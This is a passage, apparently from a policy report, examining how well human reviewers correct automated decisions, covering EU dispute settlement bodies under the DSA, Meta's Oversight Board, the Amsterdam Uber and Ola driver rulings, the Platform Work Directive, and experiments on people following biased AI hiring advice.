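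Suppose each dispute costs 100 euros, and two platforms each face 1,000 disputes. The careful platform was wrong in 100 of them and the careless one in 600. Under the current practice, each pays 100,000 euros. If platforms paid only when they lost, the careful one would pay 10,000 euros and the careless one 60,000, so the fee would work like a fine for mistakes.

Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the fees now encourage quantity at the expense of quality. They work with a group of platforms, which have an interest in paying less, but the problem is real. It is smaller if platforms that moderate carefully attract fewer disputes. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues expect platforms to have fewer disputes, and so save on fees, by improving their moderation. They have an interest too, since some work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and the others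 for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

EU lawmakers also dropped the binding rulings. Sullivan and colleagues report that experts and policymakers feared private bodies would in effect take over the work of courts. The European Commission explains that platforms must instead engage with the bodies in good faith. The platform therefore still makes the final decision about a user's freedom of expression unless the user can afford to sue.

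### How often users win

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. These figures do not separate decisions made by software from those made by people. The rate differs between services. At Tumblr, a blogging site, staff approved 3,488 appeals from users in the second half of 2025 and rejected 3,935, a reversal rate of 47% excluding duplicates, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*.

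Users take far fewer disputes to outside reviewers than to the platforms themselves. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). This is about one for every 1,900 complaints that users made inside platforms in an average year. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) adds that the Centre initially found more than 19,600 of the disputes eligible. It saw the content in nearly 5,000 of the cases it decided, and reversed the platform's decision in 74% of those.

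Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the overlapping year from April 2025 to March 2026, the Centre reversed 59% of the decisions it could review.

| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A removed post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |

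The Centre sided with the platform in about two thirds of the account suspensions it could review, so it evidently does not rule for users automatically. The fees could still give a dispute body a reason to please the users who bring it cases.

Most of the reviewed cases concerned posts that somebody wanted removed. Outside review has therefore served people who object to hate speech and scams more often than it has served people whose own posts or accounts were removed.

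### Winning by default

The table leaves out most of the Centre's decisions. If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour without judging whether the platform was right. In the year to March 2026, it made 7,378 default decisions. In cases where it looked at the content, it reversed 1,714 platform decisions and confirmed 1,193.

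Users won 88% of these cases, but the Centre found a mistake in only 17% of them, and in 72% nobody outside the platform had examined the content. A wrongly banned shopkeeper and a correctly banned fraudster would get the same default decision. The platform can also avoid an unfavourable finding by sending the Centre nothing.

The same caution applies to User Rights, which judged the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Eder and colleagues report that where User Rights expected the platform to supply the restricted content, 66% of rulings rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. User Rights rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases that received a substantive legal review.

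Missing content affects disputes about suspended accounts the most. Meta sent the Centre the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Some platforms said they could not find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile. A YouTube spokesperson argued in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. YouTube and the Centre have since agreed on how to share data. In the year to September 2026, the Centre asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 pieces of content, but Google sent only two of the items that were no longer public.

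### What platforms do with a ruling

A reversal protects someone only if the platform acts on it. User Rights, a dispute body, tracks how often complainants get what they want, either because the platform concedes early or because it follows a ruling in their favour. Eder and colleagues put the share at 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and below 7% for Meta's platforms. Under the same procedure, complainants were thus about ten times as likely to succeed against TikTok as against Meta. The mix of cases may explain part of the difference, but Meta handled content as User Rights recommended in only about 13% of cases, compared with almost 90% at TikTok.

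Meta does follow some rulings. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude from Facebook. The nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require, and Appeals Centre Europe sided with the photographer. Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

The Centre has had less success with posts it wants removed. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, a non-profit disputed hundreds of racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre found against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the comments stayed up. It had also sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three groups that campaign against hate speech, and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

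### The Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board, a different kind of outside reviewer, before the DSA existed. The Board began taking cases in 2020 and can bind the company, but it hears very few cases.

Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust that pays for the Board. This protects members' pay from a manager who dislikes a ruling, although Meta can still decide how much to add later. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose other members jointly with them. The Board now selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for her decisions about content.

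Users can appeal to the Oversight Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board picks a few that it considers difficult and important for many users. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on the post under review unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations, including those in advisory opinions such as the one on cross-check, but it doesn't have to follow them.

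| | Internal complaint | Certified dispute body | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the reviewer | The platform | The dispute body | The Board, with Meta's money held in trust |
| Who decides which cases get a review | The user | The user, within the body's scope | The Board |
| Who pays | The platform | In practice, the platform, case by case | Meta, in advance |
| Must the platform follow the result? | It makes the decision itself | No | Yes for the post, no for policy advice |

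By the end of 2021, users had sent the Board more than a million appeals, and it had decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14. In 2023 it published more than 50 decisions and overturned Meta in about nine out of ten. These include short decisions on cases where Meta admitted its mistake after the Board asked about the post.

Meta's admissions of error may be more revealing than the Board's reversal rate. In 2021 Meta re-examined 130 cases on the Board's shortlist and concluded that it had been wrong in 51 of them, even though the users had already been through its own process. Meta's staff could apparently recognise many of the mistakes, but did so only when someone outside the company was about to look at the cases.

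The Board's trust gave Appeals Centre Europe a start-up grant, so money from Meta helped create a body that now rules against Meta.

### Why the reversal rate is a poor measure

A reversal rate of 74% is not an error rate for all decisions, because people choose which ones to contest. The same is true of success rates in American insurance appeals. The reversal rate also doesn't show how many wronged people get help. If a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the number of those 50,000 posts that are restored still depends on how easy it is to appeal.

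| | Appealing is hard | Appealing is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals that users contest | 1,000 (2%) | 10,000 (20%) |
| Correct removals that users contest | 950 (0.1%) | 47,500 (5%) |
| Reversal rate | 51% | 17% |
| Wrongful removals that nobody corrects | 49,000 | 40,000 |

The easy system corrects ten times as many mistakes as the other, but its reversal rate is only a third as high. Improving its appeals could therefore make a platform look better or worse in the statistics, depending on who responds to the change.

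A few active organisations can also shift the figures. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed roughly 2,900 cases in the year to March 2026. More than 1,000 of them came from the three groups campaigning against hate speech, and it reversed the platform's decision in 68% of those. Without them, its overall reversal rate would have been about 54%, not 59%. The groups know the platforms' rules and choose posts that break them, which helps to remove hate speech but makes the sample less typical.

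The rise to 74% in the newest figures is similarly hard to interpret. The Centre has started taking disputes about scams, and it found a violation in 86% of more than 1,000 scam posts that platforms had left up after a report. But if scams made up 1,000 of the 5,000 reviewed cases, the rate for everything else was about 71%, so scams alone do not explain the increase. Platforms may also have become less accurate, or users better at choosing which cases to bring.

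### What a late remedy is worth

The Centre took 65 days on average to decide in the year to March 2026, and has since cut that by about two weeks. How much a correct ruling helps after two months depends on what the user lost. Someone who gets back 20 years of family photographs has recovered nearly everything. A shopkeeper who sells 100 euros' worth of goods a day through Instagram loses 6,500 euros in sales over 65 days, which restoring her account does not return. For the target of a racist comment, the delay may matter most, as it did under cross-check.

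User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a case, and the platform can reverse its decision immediately. Immediate reversals accounted for 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, although the rate ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Appeals Centre Europe now offers users the same option. An early settlement suits the person who complained, but it ends the case before an outsider has explained what went wrong, so the platform is less likely to correct the cause.

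### When one appeal helps thousands

A late remedy can still protect people who never appeal. In 2020 a Brazilian woman posted photographs on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. Meta's software removed the post because some of the pictures showed nipples, although the rules allowed such images for this purpose. When the Oversight Board chose the case, Meta restored the post and argued that the Board had nothing left to decide.

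The Board ruled anyway, and recommended that Meta improve its software's ability to recognise text in images, so that it would detect words such as "breast cancer". Meta did so. In one 30-day period in early 2023, the improved software sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed. At that rate, a single appeal would lead to human review of about 30,000 posts a year. The woman gained almost nothing from the ruling, because she already had her post back.

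The case is a good answer to the objection that a body with 20 decisions cannot protect millions of users, but it depended on three conditions that are often missing: the mistake had a technical cause that affected many people in the same way, the Board went beyond the individual post, and Meta chose to follow non-binding advice.

Appeals Centre Europe makes no general policy recommendations in its decisions, so any wider effect must come from patterns across cases. One of the three groups, the Slovak association digiQ, sent it posts attacking Roma, migrants and others, mostly in Slovak. The Centre reversed the platform's decision in 84% of the cases where it saw the content, which suggests a gap in Slovak-language moderation. The Centre passed examples to the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms and can fine them. The DSA lists implementing dispute bodies' decisions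 as one way those platforms can reduce risks to society. So far there is no sign that this has improved platforms' moderation of Slovak.

The European Commission is paying more attention to the system. In November 2026 it published an external study, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which found that the dispute bodies work but that their effectiveness depends partly on good-faith cooperation with platforms. The same month, the Commission made Meta's promises to simplify appeals and reports of illegal content binding, and gave it four months to comply (CEO Magazine Poland, *Meta to Simplify Facebook and Instagram Scam Reports Under EU DSA*, 2026). On 4 December it asked the public for evidence on how the DSA is working, including internal complaints and dispute bodies (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*,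 2026).

### Who cannot easily appeal

Article 21 covers only users in the EU, and Articles 20 and 21 generally exempt platforms run by small companies. A user in Brazil or Kenya can appeal to the Oversight Board, but the Board will almost certainly not choose her case.

Many people in the EU do not know that the dispute bodies exist. Platforms must tell users about them, but Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made no progress in doing so clearly. Its forms are available in seven languages, so a Slovak or Romanian user has to complete them in a foreign language. Organisations such as digiQ can manage this and submit cases in bulk, but a person who has just lost her account, and perhaps her income, has to handle the forms alone.

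People with hacked accounts often cannot appeal to an outside reviewer. Appeals Centre Europe does not take their cases, and Hungary's review body rejected some because it could not identify a platform decision that the user could challenge.

Targets of illegal posts have had trouble finding the right body to appeal to. In a submission to the German parliament's lobby register, HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, describes testing the system between April 2024 and July 2025 with 301 reports of criminal content, 134 internal complaints and 50 cases before dispute bodies. It says it took only two cases to Appeals Centre Europe because the Centre checks posts against the platform's rules, not the law. A dispute body for illegal content, including deepfakes and privacy violations, opened in September 2026 (Impress Dispute Resolutions, 2026). It is free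 to use, but a woman targeted by a fake intimate video still has to find the video, report it and wait for the platform's decision before she can appeal.

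## Uber and Ola drivers: a court examines the human check

A platform loses little by ignoring a dispute body's request for evidence, but a company that fails to produce evidence in court can lose the case. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber because the company had not shown what its staff did before it cut off drivers for alleged fraud. The same day, the court decided two related cases about the data that Uber and Ola, a ride-hailing company from India, used to manage their drivers.

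The drivers worked in Britain and Portugal, but both companies ran their European business through the Netherlands. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data, supported the drivers.

### Two employees who had to agree

Uber denied that software alone had deactivated the drivers' accounts. De Clercq's *Amsterdam district court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary of the first ruling in 2021, gives the company's description of the process:

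1. Software picks up a sign of possible fraud.
2. A specialised team investigates, using internal protocols and its own experience.
3. Uber deactivates the account only if two members of the team agree.

How well a two-person check protects drivers depends on how the two employees review cases. Suppose the software flags 100 honest drivers. If each employee wrongly confirms 20% of such cases, independently of the other, they deactivate only four drivers, but if both accept every flag, they deactivate all 100. A court that knows only that two people had to agree cannot tell whether they judged the cases independently or accepted whatever the software flagged.

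The drivers saw none of this process. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, another law firm's account, reports that Uber sent four of them messages saying that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages did not specify what the driver had done. Nobody from Uber contacted the drivers personally, according to a summary of the appeal in WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

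Among other things, Uber's systems looked for unnecessary detours that raised the fare, the Reuters journalist Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In a conversation, a driver could have explained, for example, that the passenger had asked to stop at a pharmacy.

### What the appeal judges wanted to know

The district court had accepted Uber's explanation, so it found that there had been "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

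The appeal judges wanted evidence. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków, Poland, had checked the cases, but it did not show that the team's part was more than "purely symbolic". The judges looked for three things:

- Who were the reviewers? Uber could have described their qualifications and their position in the company.
- What did they know? An employee who cannot judge whether a fraud signal is reliable has little choice but to accept it.
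- Did they speak to the driver? Uber gave no examples of such conversations.

The judges found that Uber had not proved a real human review, so they treated the deactivations as fully automated decisions. They did not find that the drivers were honest, or that nobody in Kraków had opened their files.

### Who has to prove that a review took place

In a Dutch civil case, a party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. A driver who says that nobody in the Kraków office properly reviewed her case would then have to prove that, but Uber has the case log, the reviewers' names and their training records. After the 2021 rulings, the drivers' unions complained that the court had placed too much of the burden of proof on workers, according to Pitane Blue, a Dutch transport news site.

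Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden law professor's site, raises the question of whether the appeal court partly reversed the burden of proof. The court may not have needed to, because the GDPR already requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, and judges can expect the side that holds the records to support its denial with them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied similar reasoning to public bodies in its 2024 advice on risk selection, writing that an agency must be able to account for its human intervention so that the person selected can defend herself in court.

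The burden of proof also affects which kind of review is worth paying for. Suppose a platform deactivates 1,000 drivers a year. A careful review, with a phone call and a written record, costs 60 euros per driver, and a quick click on "confirm" costs 2 euros. Twenty drivers sue, and each case the platform loses costs it 10,000 euros. After quick clicks, the platform loses one of the 20 cases if the drivers must prove that the review was nominal, and all 20 if the platform must prove that it was real. After careful reviews, the platform loses none, whoever has the burden.

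| Who has the burden of proof | Platform's cost with quick clicks | Platform's cost with careful reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The drivers | 12,000 euros | 60,000 euros |
| The platform | 202,000 euros | 60,000 euros |

Placing the burden on the platform makes careful review the cheaper choice only if at least six of the 1,000 drivers sue. Few drivers who have just lost their income can afford a lawsuit in another country, so the rule may have no effect without a union's support.

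The rule also means that a platform that reviewed a case carefully but kept poor records may lose to a driver who did commit fraud. Platforms may respond by improving their paperwork and not their reviews. The judges' questions make it harder to win with paperwork alone, because a signed form does not show what a reviewer knew or what a driver told her.

### Which decisions Article 22 covered

Losing access to the app plainly matters to a driver, so the dispute about Uber's deactivations was mainly over whether software alone had made them. Software evidently made most of the other decisions alone, and the parties disagreed about whether those decisions affected drivers significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply.

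Ola's system automatically deducted pay for rides it judged invalid. In 2021 the district court ruled that Article 22 covered these deductions and ordered Ola to explain the logic behind them. It was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), two legal scholars at Radboud University.

The Court of Appeal went further and gave drivers a right to information about the logic the companies used to match them with passengers, detect fraud and set prices, according to *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*, an event notice from the Amsterdam research institute IViR. Ola's data included a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for each driver.

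| Decision | Did Article 22 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ola's automatic pay deductions | Yes | No person took part and the driver lost pay |
| Ride allocation, pricing and fraud scores | Yes, on appeal | They affected income or could lead to serious accusations |
| Uber's deactivations for alleged fraud | No in 2021, yes on appeal | Uber had not shown that the review was real |
| Temporary blocks after a fraud signal | No in 2021 | The district court saw no lasting effect |

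Small decisions counted partly because their effects added up. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the rulings considered successive decisions, each of which affected a driver's earnings. If an algorithm gives one 12-euro ride a day to somebody else, the driver loses 3,000 euros over 250 working days. The rulings also considered the risk that an accusation of fraud would reach the licensing authority and the driver would lose her taxi licence.

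A deactivation falls outside Article 22 if the company can show that a competent person really reviewed it, even if that person made the wrong decision or cared only about the company's losses from fraud. The article therefore protects drivers against nominal review, but not against a competent reviewer who serves only the company's interests.

A person also can't sensibly review every ride offer while the passenger waits, and having a reviewer click through thousands of them would not help the drivers. In a collective claim described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber breaks the ban in Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides without human intervention. If the foundation wins, Uber would need a legal exception or a different way of running its service.

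### What the drivers obtained

The court largely granted the drivers' requests for information, according to a commentary on the three rulings by Metikoš (2023), a legal researcher in Amsterdam. Uber and Ola had to provide personal data and explain their automated decisions. Eurofound, an EU agency, records in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) that the court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

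An explanation gives the driver something to contest, though it does not restore her account. If Uber says she took 14 suspicious detours, she can look up the dates and explain why she took them.

Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties because it had still not properly explained the dismissal of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber would owe another 4,000 euros for each further day of delay. The union also says the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information because this served its business interests. It is unclear whether Ola complied.

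The penalty shows that a driver who wins in court may still not get to see how the company reached its decision. A daily charge is useful because the company would otherwise lose nothing by waiting.

### A fine for having no reviewer

A regulator can investigate automated decisions in ways a driver cannot. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

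The authority thus treated even a temporary block as significant, because the driver cannot earn money through the app while it lasts. The fine concerns decisions that nobody reviewed, so it does not settle how good a review must be. The appeal court, however, examined cases in which Uber had permanently deactivated drivers for fraud and said its staff had approved the deactivations.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. But careful review is also cheap when there are few cases. At the hypothetical 60 euros per case, reviewing all 126 would have cost 7,560 euros.

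The authority says Uber has stopped the conduct, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). That should help current drivers, but the fine does not compensate those who lost income. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### A reviewer with legal protection

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, regulates the reviewer's job in much more detail than the GDPR does. Its Articles 10 and 11 protect both employees and self-employed people who work through platforms, though Article 11 excludes some who count as business users under another EU law.

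Article 10 requires a platform to employ enough people to oversee its automated systems. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this job. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

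Under Article 11, the worker herself can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and discuss it with a contact person at the platform. If the platform closes her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or compensate her if correction is impossible.

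The two articles address all five questions about a reviewer, but the platform keeps some control over each answer.

| Question | What the directive requires | What it leaves to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the reviewer? | No dismissal, discipline or other penalty for doing the job | Choosing and paying her |
| Who can start a review, and which cases reach it? | The worker can request one, and a human must take every decision to suspend or close an account | Which other decisions staff check without a request |
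| What can the reviewer see? | Competence and training, and a contact person who discusses the facts with the worker | Which records she sees, and whether she hears the worker before deciding |
| By whose losses do managers judge her work? | A regular evaluation of the effects on workers | Her targets, such as cases closed per hour |
| Does a disagreement stop the harm in time? | Authority to override, and a reply and correction within two weeks | Whether the account stays closed in the meantime |

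### How far the protection goes

The ban on punishing reviewers adds a protection that both the GDPR and the AI Act lack. In Michigan, CSG proposed that examiners who disagreed with the software would need a manager's approval. A platform could still require such approval, but this would be hard to reconcile with reviewers' authority to override the software, and the platform could not discipline them for using that authority.

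The ban may be hard to enforce, because a manager who dislikes overrides will rarely give them as the reason for a dismissal. If a driver shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed her for using her rights under the directive, the platform must prove that it had another reason. The directive does not expressly extend this rule to reviewers. A reviewer dismissed for "low productivity" after overriding many deactivations may therefore face the same problem as the Uber drivers, because the evidence is in the company's files.

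The ban also has little effect when a reviewer never disagrees. A platform has no need to punish reviewers if it hires people who see their job as catching fraud and gives them three minutes per case. A human would formally take each decision, as the directive requires, and a court would again have to find out what that human did. But the driver would have more evidence than the four in Amsterdam had, because she would have written reasons and a written reply. The directive also requires that courts be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence.

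Workers' representatives can find problems that a reviewer of individual cases would miss. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A reviewer could have confirmed that a rider had missed her shift, but a representative who knew that the absent riders had been on strike could have objected to the rule itself. Representatives need the platform's cooperation to do this, and the European trade union confederation ETUC (2026) complains that in many countries platforms refuse to engage constructively with unions.

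Workers can be harmed without any decision they could contest. In Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. A driver who accepts such a ride keeps her account, so nobody reviews what happened. The evaluation every two years could uncover this problem if representatives ask drivers about it.

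The directive's clearest improvement on a court case is speed. The drivers in Amsterdam waited more than two years for the appeal ruling after losing in the district court. But a driver may still lose two weeks' income under the directive, because it does not require the platform to reopen her account during the review.

Many people may need such a correction. Nearly a third of the platform workers whom Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared, so roughly one in seven respondents had been wrongly deactivated. The rate in Europe could be quite different, because Texas has no comparable law and deactivated workers may have been more willing to answer the survey.

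### Four countries met the deadline

Of the EU's 27 member states, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans by then, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

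The European Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws.

A worker generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until national law gives effect to it. Most EU countries have not yet done this, so a driver there who loses her account must still use Article 22 of the GDPR. A platform there can still discipline a reviewer who sides with a driver, unless national employment law prevents it. The directive does not apply in Britain, so it will not help the British drivers who brought most of the Amsterdam cases.

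## Experiments on recruiters who review AI recommendations

A driver who loses her account at least knows what happened and can ask for a reviewer. If software ranks a job applicant too low, she often gets a standard rejection or no reply, and cannot tell whether anyone read her application.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical hiring process, in which a recruiter shortlists applicants and a hiring manager interviews them and decides whom to hire. Software can score the applicants, so the recruiter sees a number beside each CV. It can also rank them, so she starts at the top and stops when she has enough, or filter them, so she never sees applications below a threshold. When many people apply, scores and rankings work much like filters, because the recruiter doesn't have time to read every application. Aka and colleagues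 advertised one job for a junior software engineer and received 34,493 applications. A recruiter who spent one minute on each would need more than 14 forty-hour weeks to read them all.

### The applicants a recruiter never sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them, half women and half men, could do it well. Software shows the recruiter 50 applicants. She invites everyone on the list who could do the job well and no one else.

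| | Suitable women | Suitable men | Unsuitable applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 50 | 50 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Shown to the recruiter | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Invited | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Never seen | 40 | 30 | 880 | 950 |

A suitable man has a 40% chance of an invitation and a suitable woman a 20% chance, although the recruiter treated everyone on her list fairly. She can help at most 10 of the 50 suitable women by using the list, because the others are not on it.

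Like Rotterdam's welfare consultants, the recruiter cannot tell from the cases she sees that the selection is skewed. But the consultants met the people the model had wrongly picked and could clear them. In hiring, being picked is the benefit, so the wronged applicants are the suitable people the software passed over, and the recruiter never meets them. The employer hardly suffers, because it has 30 suitable people for one job. It could discover the problem by having someone read a random 100 of the 950 unseen applications. These would contain about seven suitable people on average, which suggests that the software missed about 70 in total. At a minute per application, the check would take less than two hours.

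### The University of Washington experiment

A recruiter can still correct the software's advice about the people she does see. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 University of Washington paper by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether reviewers resist racially biased advice. The researchers found 528 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and did not look for recruiters. About two in five said they had a little experience of hiring or managing staff.

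Each participant worked on four vacancies and had four minutes per vacancy to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Of the 16 occupations in the experiment, eight were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

The five candidates were fictional men. Two were White, and another two were either both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four had similar qualifications, and their names and memberships, such as in a student association, indicated their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him. They also removed some trials because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 decisions. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified men had to take two from one group and one from the other, so the researchers counted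 how often two of the three were White.

Participants received no recommendations for the first vacancy. For the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers wrote these themselves to control the bias:

- Neutral advice recommended one White candidate and one other.
- Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models had when the researchers tested them on CVs. Some participants saw the same bias in reverse.
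- Severely biased advice recommended both men from one group and neither from the other.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates (well-paid / poorly paid jobs) | Participants favoured White candidates, well-paid jobs | Participants favoured White candidates, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% / 50% | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 73.7% / 76.5% | 75.0% | 70.4% |
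| Moderately biased against them | 26.3% / 23.5% | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% / 100% | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% / 0% | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Choices made with neutral advice did not differ significantly from those made with none. Moderately biased advice shifted choices to the point where they did not differ significantly from the advice. However, three of the eight comparisons with neutral or no advice were not statistically significant. Participants resisted severely biased advice a little, but still followed it in roughly 85 to 90% of decisions.

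Following the advice was more reasonable than it appears from the figures, though it looks like automation bias. The candidates were about equally good, so participants who used the recommendation to break a tie did not choose a worse employee. They also saw biased advice only twice, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. But an employer that filled a thousand jobs this way would discriminate on a large scale, even if each decision seemed harmless to the person who made it.

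Distrusting the advice gave participants limited protection against its bias. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when severely biased advice favoured non-White candidates.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, here to reveal associations between race and social status. Employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could lead to a 13% increase in the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

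That result is weaker than it sounds, because the order of the tasks had a significant effect only in combination with the status of the job, and no direct comparison between groups was significant. The trend favoured Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the trend arose because participants chose them less often for poorly paid jobs, which would not help an Asian candidate who had applied for one. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their decisions.

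### Do explanations help reviewers notice bias?

Explaining each recommendation might help if reviewers follow biased advice because they cannot see the bias. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested this with 294 people from Prolific, who were not recruiters either. Each participant chose between two fictional candidates 60 times: 20 times alone, 20 times with an AI assistant and 20 times alone again. In the middle round, 14 of the pairs were a man and a woman, and the assistant recommended the same sex in all 14. Half of the groups also saw a reason, such as that the assistant would have chosen the other candidate if her education had been better.

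Participants followed the advice about 70% of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference. When Kuhl and Bush asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool, only eight people mentioned any systematic bias. The question was optional, so others may have noticed bias without reporting it.

The explanations did affect the last round, after the assistant was removed. People who had seen no explanations tended to favour the sex its recommendations had favoured, while people who had seen explanations tended to favour the other. This result comes from only 130 participants, and it is not clearly an improvement, since replacing a bias against women with one against men does little for applicants.

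The explanations were also misleading, because the assistant chose by sex and then named a qualification in which the rejected candidate was weaker. A reviewer who checked the reason would have found that the candidate's education really was weaker, and might have trusted the advice more.

An explanation that points to the AI's possible bias may work better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without relevant expertise to grant or refuse parole to fictional prisoners. Each participant decided alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone.

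The chart itself may explain only a little of the improvement in fairness. The researchers had balanced the recommendations so that the advice was not biased, and adding the chart improved fairness only marginally over the advice alone. They had also generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment could not test whether people correct the bias of a real system.

In an earlier experiment on loans, reported in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people working with a biased model made fairer decisions than the model did alone. Explanations combined with warnings about bias helped them recognise the bias but not correct it.

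### What working professionals did

The human resources and banking professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed advice much less than the volunteers in Washington did. Gaudeul and colleagues showed each of them 12 pairs of applicants. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. A model that favoured men and Germans led them to discriminate against women and Italians. A model that ignored sex and nationality removed the bias against men, but not the bias based on nationality.

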